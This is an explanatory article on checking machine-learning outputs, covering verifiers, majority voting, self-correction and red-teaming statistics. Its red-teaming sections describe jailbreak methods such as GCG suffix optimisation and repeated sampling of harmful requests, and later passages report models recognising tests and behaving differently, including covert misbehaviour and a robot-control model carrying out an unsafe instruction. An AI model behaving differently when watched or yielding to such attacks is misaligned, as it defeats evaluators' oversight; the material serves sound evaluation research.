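# Checking the Outputs of Machine-Learning Systems: Red Teaming, Self-Critique, Consistency Probing and Generated Tests, and Why Errors Remain

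## What does it mean to check a model's output?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written out by a programmer. The best-known kind today, the large language model, takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of software. Training does not guarantee that any particular answer is right, so developers check the outputs. They commonly do this in four ways: they attack the model with requests chosen to make it fail (red teaming), ask it to criticise its own answer (self-critique), compare several of its answers with one another (consistency probing), and run tests that a model wrote (generated tests). All four methods catch errors, but none eliminates them across tasks in general, although errors do come close to zero on some narrow kinds of task.

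Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, sets two minimum requirements for any model that people would trust in an aircraft or a power plant. Its outputs must be accurate for the intended use, and the same input must always give the same output. Consistency alone is of little use, since a program can return the same wrong answer every time.

### One request, four checks

Suppose a programmer asks a model to write a function that merges overlapping date ranges. Given 1–5 March and 4–9 March, the function should return 1–9 March. The usual method sorts the ranges by start date and goes through them in order. If the next range starts on or before the day the current one ends, the function joins the two and keeps the later end date. An easy mistake is to always keep the second range's end date. This makes no difference when the second range ends later, as in the example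 above. But given 1–10 March and 2–5 March, the faulty function returns 1–5 March instead of 1–10 March.

A red team would search for requests that lead the model to write a bad function. One tester might ask for ranges with missing end dates, and another might paste in old code with a misleading comment and ask the model to extend it. Any failure they find is real, but if they find none, the model may still fail on requests they did not try.

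For self-critique, the programmer gives the function back to the model and asks it to find and fix mistakes. The model may notice that the end date is wrong, but it may also miss the error or change code that was already correct.

Consistency probing means asking the model for the function ten times, running all ten versions on the same lists of dates and comparing the results. If nine versions return 1–10 March and one returns 1–5 March, at least one version is wrong. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, would pick the right result here. The comparison would not detect a mistake that all ten versions share.

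With generated tests, a model writes example inputs and predicts their results, and the programmer runs the function on those inputs. The tests expose the mistake if one of them has a range inside another, but not if they all use only staggered ranges.

### What counts as an error, and on which inputs

Calling the function wrong requires a specification, a statement of what a correct output must satisfy. The programmer's request was incomplete. It left open whether 1–5 March and 6–9 March, which touch without overlapping, should become a single range, and what the function should return for an empty list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same difficulty in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems. Some solutions to one problem failed because they raised an error on an empty list, where the answer key returned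 an empty list. The paper notes that the problem descriptions are often ambiguous about such cases.

Once there is a specification, the error rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated source, on which the system's output is wrong. The rate depends on the source, so a model has no single error rate. To use invented figures, a model might get the date function wrong on 2 in 100 requests from a programming course and on 15 in 100 from a hotel chain's booking department, where date ranges cross time zones and some guests have no departure date.

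Even the wording of a request can change the figure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. They rephrased each task five ways without changing its meaning. Some models' success depended on the phrasing substantially more than others', and many remained sensitive to it. Errors in the answer key can change the figure too. One of the two test sets simulates customer service for an airline, and earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, measured accuracy rose across the board, because some of the errors counted against the models had been mistakes in the key.

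These are all average-case figures, which describe what happens on inputs drawn from some ordinary source. Worst-case error is the error on the most damaging input anyone could supply, and it can be much higher. A model that fails on one ordinary request in a thousand may fail every time for someone who has found a phrase that triggers the failure, so a good record on clean data is no evidence of how the model handles an adversary. Carchidi relays a comparison with an all-terrain car, which has to cope with smooth roads (clean data), bumpy roads (faulty data), bad weather (unfamiliar data) and somebody tampering with the GPS (an adversary).

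An error rate also counts every error alike. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 survey, points out that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, and that average accuracy hides this difference. For example, a date function that silently drops five days from a booking may do far more harm than one that crashes at once and wastes a minute of the programmer's time.

### Errors that vary and errors that recur

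A model's errors can be random or systematic. Random error varies between attempts at the same input, so the model may get a request right once and wrong the next time. Systematic error recurs on most or all attempts. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. Model A has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request, while model B always gets 90 out of 100 requests right and the other ten wrong. A test with one attempt per request would give both about the same score. After a wrong answer, asking again will often get a correct one from model A but never from model B.

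Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, they compute (2*p* − 1)² and average it over tasks. The result is 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task is a coin toss. Model A would score 0.64 and model B would score 1, with identical accuracy. (A high score is therefore no compliment in itself.)

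Real systems show both kinds of error. Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency over five runs per task, even though they switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice on the models that allow it. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the servers are enough to make runs differ. Evidence that errors recur comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs. The 83% includes sets of successes, so it is not the share of errors that recur. Zhao also warns that runs launched together may share an infrastructure fault, which would make them agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Still, the wide gap suggests that a good part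 of an agent's failures are tied to particular tasks and would recur on a second try.

### Verifiers and what their approval is worth

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a test suite, a second model, a person or a proof checker. It can accept a wrong output (a false accept), like the faulty date function that passed a round of staggered tests, or reject a correct one (a false reject), as when a test requires the merged ranges in reverse order, an order nobody asked for.

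Stroebl and colleagues examined false accepts by checking solutions against both HumanEval's original tests and a much larger hidden set. One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A solution that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another solution failed on an empty list, which the original tests did not include.

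A programmer who receives an accepted function wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, so they need the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. This is easy to confuse with the verifier's false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Bayes' rule converts one into the other.

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *a* the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Out of everything the model produces, a share *e* × *b* is wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − *e*) × *a* is right and accepted. Together these make up all the accepted outputs, so

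error rate among accepted outputs = *e* × *b* / (*e* × *b* + (1 − *e*) × *a*)

Take a model that is wrong 10% of the time and a verifier that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. For 1,000 functions the counts are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 accepted functions, 20 are wrong, or about 2.3%. The check has cut the error rate to less than a quarter of what it was, but it has also rejected 45 correct functions.

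The three inputs affect the error rate among accepted functions by different amounts. A verifier that never rejected a right answer would only lower that rate from 2.3% to 2.2%, while halving the false-accept rate to 10% would lower it to about 1.2%. Passing a given test suite is also weaker evidence of correctness when the requests are harder. If the programmer moved on to requests that the model gets wrong half the time, the original verifier would leave about 17% of accepted functions wrong.

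The figure is exactly zero only if *e* × *b* is zero. Either the model makes no errors on that source of inputs, or the verifier rejects every wrong output that the model actually produces there. In the running example, the second condition requires every faulty date function to fail at least one test. The number of false rejects doesn't affect whether the figure is zero. Neither does the number of attempts, because repeated sampling, in which the programmer draws new functions until one passes, doesn't change *b*. Stroebl and colleagues use the term "oracle verifier" only for a checker with no false accepts, such as a proof checker in mathematics, and note that most domains don't have one.

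In practice, *b* is also hard to estimate because it depends on which mistakes reach the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the fuller tests more often than those from stronger models. Part of this difference follows from the formula, since a weaker model has a larger *e*. The researchers suspect that weaker models also write more fragile code, which happens to pass because the tests have gaps. Either way, a developer who has measured a verifier on one model's output should measure it again before relying on it for another's.

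### Nines, and long chains of steps

Engineers count reliability in nines, where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts the number of errors to a tenth. VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calls a demonstration that works 90% of the time "just the first nine" and offers the practical rule of thumb that every nine takes the same amount of work. How many nines a system needs depends on whether someone checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that if a person reviews the work, an agent can be helpful even when one task in ten goes wrong without warning, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable if the agent acted alone. For comparison, they cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

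Even a low error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose the date function is one of a hundred steps in building a booking system, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the project. The chance of completing the project is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such projects, the model would need to succeed about 99.99% of the time at each step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule: if a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps without error is *p* to the power *t*, and the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At 99% per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps; at 99.9%, about 693. Small error rates therefore make long tasks likely to fail, and small improvements in per-step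 accuracy let a model complete much longer ones. The rule assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how well those assumptions hold. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but in the basic test, where models answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

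Other results are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models and argues that success decays faster than simple compounding predicts. For one model, Qwen3 30B, compounding from its score on short tasks predicts 33% on long ones, but it scored 22%. The ten-model average, however, fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation predicts roughly 34%. Averaging over unequal models explains some of that difference, but the claim looks better supported for particular models than for the group. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes a successful computation of MD5, a checksum that one wrong intermediate value will almost certainly spoil, through 196 dependent steps. At 99% accuracy per step, such a chain would succeed about 14% of the time. The method included repeating elementary arithmetic and comparing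 the answers, so it succeeded partly because of checking.

Extrapolating to high reliability is harder still. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, and each further nine of reliability divides the length by ten. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data found that a risk that falls as the task proceeds fits better. Zhao objects that the curve cannot show this, because if tasks differ in difficulty, the overall risk will appear to fall even when the risk within each task is constant or rising. Two curves that fit the data about equally well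 give task lengths at 99% reliability that differ by a factor of twenty, and Ord calls these lengths "deeply uncertain".

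## Why does repetition drive errors to zero elsewhere in computing, and not here?

In much of computing, a programmer can turn an unreliable program into a procedure that almost never fails by running it many times and taking the most common answer. Computer scientists call this amplification. A language model is also an unreliable program that anyone can run many times, but taking its most common answer removes only some of its errors.

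### Voting on a randomised algorithm

A randomised algorithm makes some of its choices at random, so two runs on the same input can give different answers. Suppose one such algorithm answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability 2/3, whatever the input. A single run is wrong a third of the time, a majority vote over three runs about 26% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 runs about 12%.

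A short calculation gives the general pattern. Out of *k* runs, the expected number of right answers is 2*k*/3. The vote can go wrong only if no more than *k*/2 answers are right, which means that the count has to fall at least *k*/6 short of what we expect. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that a count over *k* independent runs falls short by *a* or more with probability at most exp(−2*a*²/*k*). Putting in *a* = *k*/6 gives

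probability that the vote is wrong ≤ exp(−*k*/18)

To bring this down to a chosen failure probability δ, the programmer needs *k* = 18 ln(1/δ) runs. That is about 124 runs for one error in a thousand and about 249 for one in a million. Each further nine costs about 41 more runs, no matter how many nines the programmer already has. (The bound is cautious, so the true numbers are somewhat lower.)

The 2/3 figure is arbitrary. An algorithm that is right only 51% of the time on every input needs far more runs, about 34,500 for an error rate of one in a thousand, but reducing that rate to one in a million still only doubles the number of runs. Computer scientists write this rule as O(log(1/δ)), meaning that the number of runs needed to reach failure probability δ grows no faster than a constant times log(1/δ). Error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over noisy lines, often achieve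 a similar tradeoff.

The guarantee holds only if the runs are independent and the algorithm is right more often than wrong on every input. The 2/3 is a probability over the algorithm's own random choices, so it holds for the hardest input as well as the average one.

### A much steeper price for neural networks

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, compared neural networks with this standard in a comment on Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), an online post about avoiding a catastrophe from AI. The discussion was about whether an AI system could deceive people so reliably that nobody would catch it, and Barak doubted that such reliability could be reached with little computation. He argued that when developers scale up a neural network with *k* times as much computation, the error falls only as *k*^(−α), where α is a constant smaller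 than one, so cutting the error by a factor of *r* takes *r*^(1/α) times as much computation.

The table compares the two rules, with computation measured in multiples of a single run and each curve starting from an error of 1. The exponents are only illustrative, since Barak gave no value for α.

| Error to reach | Voting, exp(−*k*/18) | Power law, α = 1 | Power law, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 124 | 1,000 | 1 million |
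| 1 in 1,000,000 | 249 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

When α is 1/2, reducing errors a thousandfold takes a million times as much computation under the power law, whereas voting needs 124 runs. Reducing them another thousandfold doubles the number of runs for voting, but multiplies the computation under the power law by another million. Even the middle column understates the computation needed under Barak's description, which puts α below one.

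His claim about scaling concerns the network as a whole. He was more tentative about inference-time compute, the computation used when someone runs a trained model. He knew of no way to make it grow only logarithmically, and the field seemed stuck with compute that grows as a power of 1/δ, but he did not prove that a better method is impossible. He also noted that ChatGPT at the time used the same amount of computation for a joke as for medical advice. He expected this to change, and it has since done so.

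A reply in the same thread pointed out that people are also quite unreliable, but become highly reliable by consulting one another, following procedures and taking more care when it matters. An AI system with a mediocre baseline might do the same. Barak agreed that this was a likely path, though he thought the extra effort might be noticeable. The reply makes a good point, but colleagues and procedures help partly because they bring in something the first person lacked, which doesn't happen when the same model is asked the same question again.

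In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), Barak wrote that for high-stakes uses, developers should be able to make a system comply with its specification to any number of nines, possibly by spending resources that grow with the reliability required. He added, "We don't know how to do this today." His example of high reliability was commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines. Nines are therefore possible without repetition, but getting them can be slow. By Barak's account, deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly a hundred.

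### Voting finds the most common answer, right or wrong

Independence, one of the two conditions behind the voting bound, holds fairly well when a programmer samples the same model again. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed records in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

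Majority voting requires a model to be right more often than wrong on every input, and models don't meet this condition because some of their errors are systematic. Suppose a hotel chain writes the day first, so that 03/04 means 3 April, and the model usually reads it as 4 March. Most of the functions it writes in a hundred attempts will start the booking in March, and the vote will pick one of them.

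*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states what voting does guarantee. Let *m* be the number of different answers a model might give to an input, and let γ be the gap in probability between its most common answer and the runner-up. A vote over *K* independent samples returns the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (*m* − 1) × exp(−*K*γ²/2)

If a model has three possible answers and gives the most common one 20 percentage points more often than the next, about 380 samples are enough to identify the most common answer with 99.9% probability. The chance of misidentifying it falls exponentially with the number of samples, but repetition doesn't establish whether that answer is correct.

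When there are many possible answers, voting is more useful than the yes-or-no calculation suggests, because the correct answer can win without a majority. In Bay and Yearick's records, the small model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was its most common one on 45%. On those problems, its mistakes were spread over many wrong answers, so none of them got enough votes to win.

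If the most common answer is wrong, however, extra votes make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. By a bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), a vote over 100 attempts is right at most 8% of the time, and a vote over 272 attempts at most about 0.1% of the time. The chance of a correct result falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the chance of an error does when a randomised algorithm is repeated.

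As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of inputs on which the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right two-thirds of the time on 95% of inputs but only one time in five on the other 5%.

| Votes per input | Error on the 95% | Error on the 5% | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 80% | 35.7% |
| 11 | 12.2% | 98.8% | 16.5% |
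| 125 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | at most 5.1% |
| 249 | under 0.0001% | over 99.9% | 5.0% |

The early votes look like a triumph, since 11 of them cut the error rate by more than half. But someone who extrapolated from the top of the table and ordered a million votes per input would still get 5% of the answers wrong. One in a thousand is out of reach by this method, and one in a million even more so. (The overall rate can dip a little below its final value if the hard inputs are close to a tie, because the right answer then sometimes wins by luck. More votes remove the luck.)

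With real models, the accuracy of voting levels off in the same way. Bay and Yearick also used up to 10,000 recorded attempts at each of a set of grade-school word problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, voting levelled off at 87% correct, although every problem had at least one correct answer among the attempts. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it levelled off at 97%, which no number of extra votes on the smaller model would have reached. These are small or fairly old models, and such models can do much worse on harder material. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting backfired on most of a set of 198 difficult science questions for two small models.

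The floor therefore differs for every model and every source of inputs. It need not be high, but more votes will not lower it. To do that, a developer has to change which answer is most common, for instance with a better model or a clearer request, or find a verifier that can recognise a correct answer in the minority. A verifier can help only if at least one of the responses is correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the responses in 87.7%. Even a perfect verifier would have had no correct response to choose in about one case in eight.

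### Spreading a hard input over random ones

Voting stops helping on a hard input because every repetition gives the model that same input. Some mathematical functions avoid this problem because they are randomly self-reducible, which means that their value at a chosen input can be calculated from their values at random inputs. Feigenbaum and Fortnow define this formally in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*. The probabilities of drawing each random input may depend only on the length of the original input, and a quick calculation must recover the right answer for at least three-quarters of the random draws.

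For example, suppose a program multiplies two numbers from 0 to 100 and returns the remainder after division by 101. It is wrong on at most one in 16 of all possible pairs, including 37 and 52. Their product is 1,924, so the correct remainder is 5, but the program returns 6 every time. Running it repeatedly and taking a majority vote therefore can't correct the error.

Instead of asking for 37 × 52, the user picks a random number, say 90, and writes 37 as 90 + 48, since 138 leaves a remainder of 37. Another random number, 15, splits 52 into 15 + 37. Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, and the program computes each one:

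- 90 × 15 leaves 37
- 90 × 37 leaves 98
- 48 × 15 leaves 13
- 48 × 37 leaves 59

The four remainders add up to 207, which leaves 5, the correct answer. The user has done nothing harder than addition and subtraction.

Each of the four pairs, taken on its own, is equally likely to be any pair, so the program gets it wrong with probability at most 1/16. The chance that it gets at least one of the four wrong is then at most 4/16, so a round is right at least three-quarters of the time. Voting works again because the procedure is now right more often than wrong on every input, including 37 and 52. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, gives the number of rounds as 12 ln(1/β) for a failure probability of β. That comes to 83 rounds, or 332 calls to the program, for one error in a thousand, and 166 rounds for one in a million.

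The user still has to know that the program is right on most pairs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, paired each corrector with a tester that needs no answer key. As Warmbrand explains, the tester for this kind of multiplication draws random numbers and checks that the program's results for *x*₁ × *y* and *x*₂ × *y* add up to its result for (*x*₁ + *x*₂) × *y*. A program that always returned 0 would pass that check, so the tester also checks that raising *x* by one raises the result by *y*. With high probability, the tester passes any program that is wrong on at most one pair in 864 and fails any that is wrong on one in 16 or more. Agreement among answers is good evidence here because we know from the mathematics exactly how correct answers must be related.

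Besides multiplication, the approach works for polynomials in many variables, as long as their degree is not too high, an observation Feigenbaum and Fortnow credit to Richard Lipton. To find the value at a chosen point, the user draws a random line through that point and asks for values elsewhere on the line. Along the line the polynomial has only one variable, so if its degree is *d*, then *d* + 1 values determine it, including its value at the chosen point. Lipton also noted that this applies to the permanent, a quantity that is computed from a table of numbers and is very hard to calculate in general.

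Many other problems probably have no such structure. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that NP-complete problems, a large family that includes many puzzles of scheduling and routing, have no random self-reduction that chooses all its random inputs in advance, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Difficulty is not what rules them out, since the same paper found random self-reductions for some problem classes that researchers believe to be harder still. (Those reductions can choose later inputs in the light of earlier answers.)

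The corrector treats the program as a black box, so a language model could replace it, provided that the model multiplied random pairs correctly often enough. But most of what people ask language models to do is unlike multiplication. To correct the hotel's date function this way, a programmer would need to replace the request with random requests that don't share the original difficulty, then combine the answers by a rule much simpler than writing the function. Rephrasing the request doesn't achieve this, because the model can misread 03/04 in every version. Asking for unrelated functions would avoid the difficulty, but no known rule combines them into the function the hotel needs. Splitting the request into smaller ones, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano's amplification proposals do with hard questions, comes closer. But the smaller requests still depend on the original, and the model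 will have to interpret 03/04 in one of them.

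## What does red teaming find, and how small an error rate can testing establish?

Taking more votes does not help on inputs that a model usually gets wrong, so a developer needs to find these inputs and estimate how common they are. Red teaming finds them, but estimating their frequency takes a different kind of test, and the number of trials it needs grows quickly as the error rate shrinks.

### How a red team works

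A red team tester repeatedly chooses an input, runs the model on it, scores the output and uses the result to choose the next input. For example, a tester looking for faulty date functions might start with an ordinary request and, if the model handles it correctly, try again with a misleading comment in the code. In automated red teaming, one model writes the requests, the model under test answers them, and a judge, often a third model, marks which answers count as failures.

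Many red teams try to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a phishing website. Some programs write thousands of differently worded requests and test which ones work. Others keep revising the same request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, adds a string of characters to the request and changes the string over hundreds of steps to make the model more likely to comply.

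Once the red team has found inputs that make the model fail, the developer can train the model on them, filter out similar inputs, and keep the original inputs as tests for later versions. The changed model may then fail on other inputs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) therefore recommends red teaming in cycles, especially after a change to the application's structure.

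Red teaming doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into the failures it finds. If 30 of 100 red-team requests fail, the error rate on a hotel's everyday requests may still be far below 30%, because the testers picked requests that seemed likely to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program that optimises its inputs can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. It can also miss failures by searching among the wrong kinds of input.

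### Why a failure is proof and a clean result is not

One faulty date function disproves the claim that a model never writes one, and anyone can confirm the mistake by running the function on 1–10 March and 2–5 March. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". A hundred correct functions are much weaker evidence that the model never fails, since a model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass a hundred-request test about 90% of the time.

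Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the evidence from a failure with the evidence from a clean result using a likelihood ratio, which is how probable a result is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under another. Suppose we are testing whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all, and the test reports a failure by mistake one time in 100. A reproduced failure then favours "it can" over "it cannot" by about 100 to 1. If the failure is rare, a clean result is almost equally probable under both hypotheses, so it is only weak evidence that the model cannot produce the output.

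### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, but the term covers more than one quantity. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average share of attempts that succeed from the share of the attacker's goals, such as getting phishing instructions, for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the average is 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts at the same goal is 98%.

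Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B. The study reported success on 89% of goals for its own method, which varies the settings that control the model's word choice, and on 31% for GCG. But the first figure was based on the most promising of 392 responses per goal and the second on only one response per goal, so the figures can't show which attack is better.

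The number of attempts can matter more than the cleverness of the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes word choice very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that allowed about as many attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but a new attack should at least do better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

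The judge's mistakes also affect the rate. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = (share of real successes flagged) × *α* + (share of failed attacks flagged) × (1 − *α*)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it flags 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues give this pair of reported rates as an example. They also note that judges have mistaken one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one far more often than they make such mistakes on other models.

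*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had marked as harmful. A classifier built for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. In one comparison of attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. That attack makes many attempts and counts any flagged response as a success, so each attempt adds another chance of a false flag.

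Red-teaming results can mislead because some of the test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from one study and found that one of them asked only for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would get a bad score partly for answers that the policy allows.

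Two rates are comparable if they come from the same suitable requests, count successes the same way, allow the same number of attempts, and use a judge with measured error rates on each system. Published studies often don't report enough for readers to check whether they meet these conditions.

### What a clean result rules out

To estimate an ordinary error rate, a developer has to sample inputs at random from the source that matters, rather than search for failures. Suppose a programmer draws *n* of the hotel's requests and the model gets every one right. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The programmer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*, because a model with a higher rate would get all *n* right less than one time in 20.

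| Independent trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Kaur traces the 3/*n* rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Confirming each further nine of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, takes ten times as many trials. Voting on a randomised algorithm adds a nine for about 41 more runs, so where voting works, achieving high reliability takes far fewer runs than confirming it by testing.

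The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Running 100 requests ten times each gives 1,000 results, but if the model's errors are systematic, the repeats add almost no information, and the upper bound on the error rate is closer to 3% than to 0.3%. Testing 1,000 light rewordings of the same 100 requests may be little better.

It also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only a share *r* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). Gao measured a share of 65% for the best of the three general-purpose judges and 6% for the worst. With 1,000 clean trials, the bound would be about 0.46% for the best judge and 5% for the worst.

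The bound is an average-case figure, so it covers only inputs that resemble the test inputs, not those an adversary would choose. Even if a test on the hotel's own requests finds no errors, the result may stop applying when the hotel opens a branch in another time zone.

Kaur argues that critics should not conclude from this that safety tests are worthless. AdvBench, a well-known test set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on a test of that size, the result favours a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Even with 100,000 prompts, a result with no harmful answers favours the lower of two rates, one half the other, by less than 2 to 1 once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. After checking eight sets of safety tests, Kaur concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several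 orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

Kaur also claims that at a 1% rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true, but a single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because we would expect about five failures at 1%. One failure is weak evidence about the rate, but it proves that the model can fail.

### When the model recognises the test

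A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, so a test that finds no faults may show only how the model behaves when tested. Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

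It is less settled whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

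*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% of the others. Obvious hazards might have led the model both to mention a test and to act more cautiously, and the researchers saw no systematic influence of these mentions on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that the scene was a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

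### Looking for errors where they cluster

Random sampling wastes most of its trials on inputs the model handles well. A developer would need around ten million runs to measure an error rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value, rather than just set an upper limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number of runs needed by first learning where a model fails. They took nine grade-school word problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem.

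The errors were heavily concentrated in versions of a problem with particular numbers. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of one model's failures came from versions where the ratio had 1 cup of water. The model converted the cup into teaspoons, although the problem didn't call for it. For another model, 82% of the failures on one problem came from versions where a fraction was 2/7. In one example, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

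The researchers' program starts by drawing every value equally often. It records which values appear in the failures, draws those more often in the next round, and repeats this ten times. To recover the error rate on ordinary problems, the researchers then weight each failure less the more they oversampled its input. If a value that appears in 1 in 100 ordinary problems now appears in half the draws, a failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

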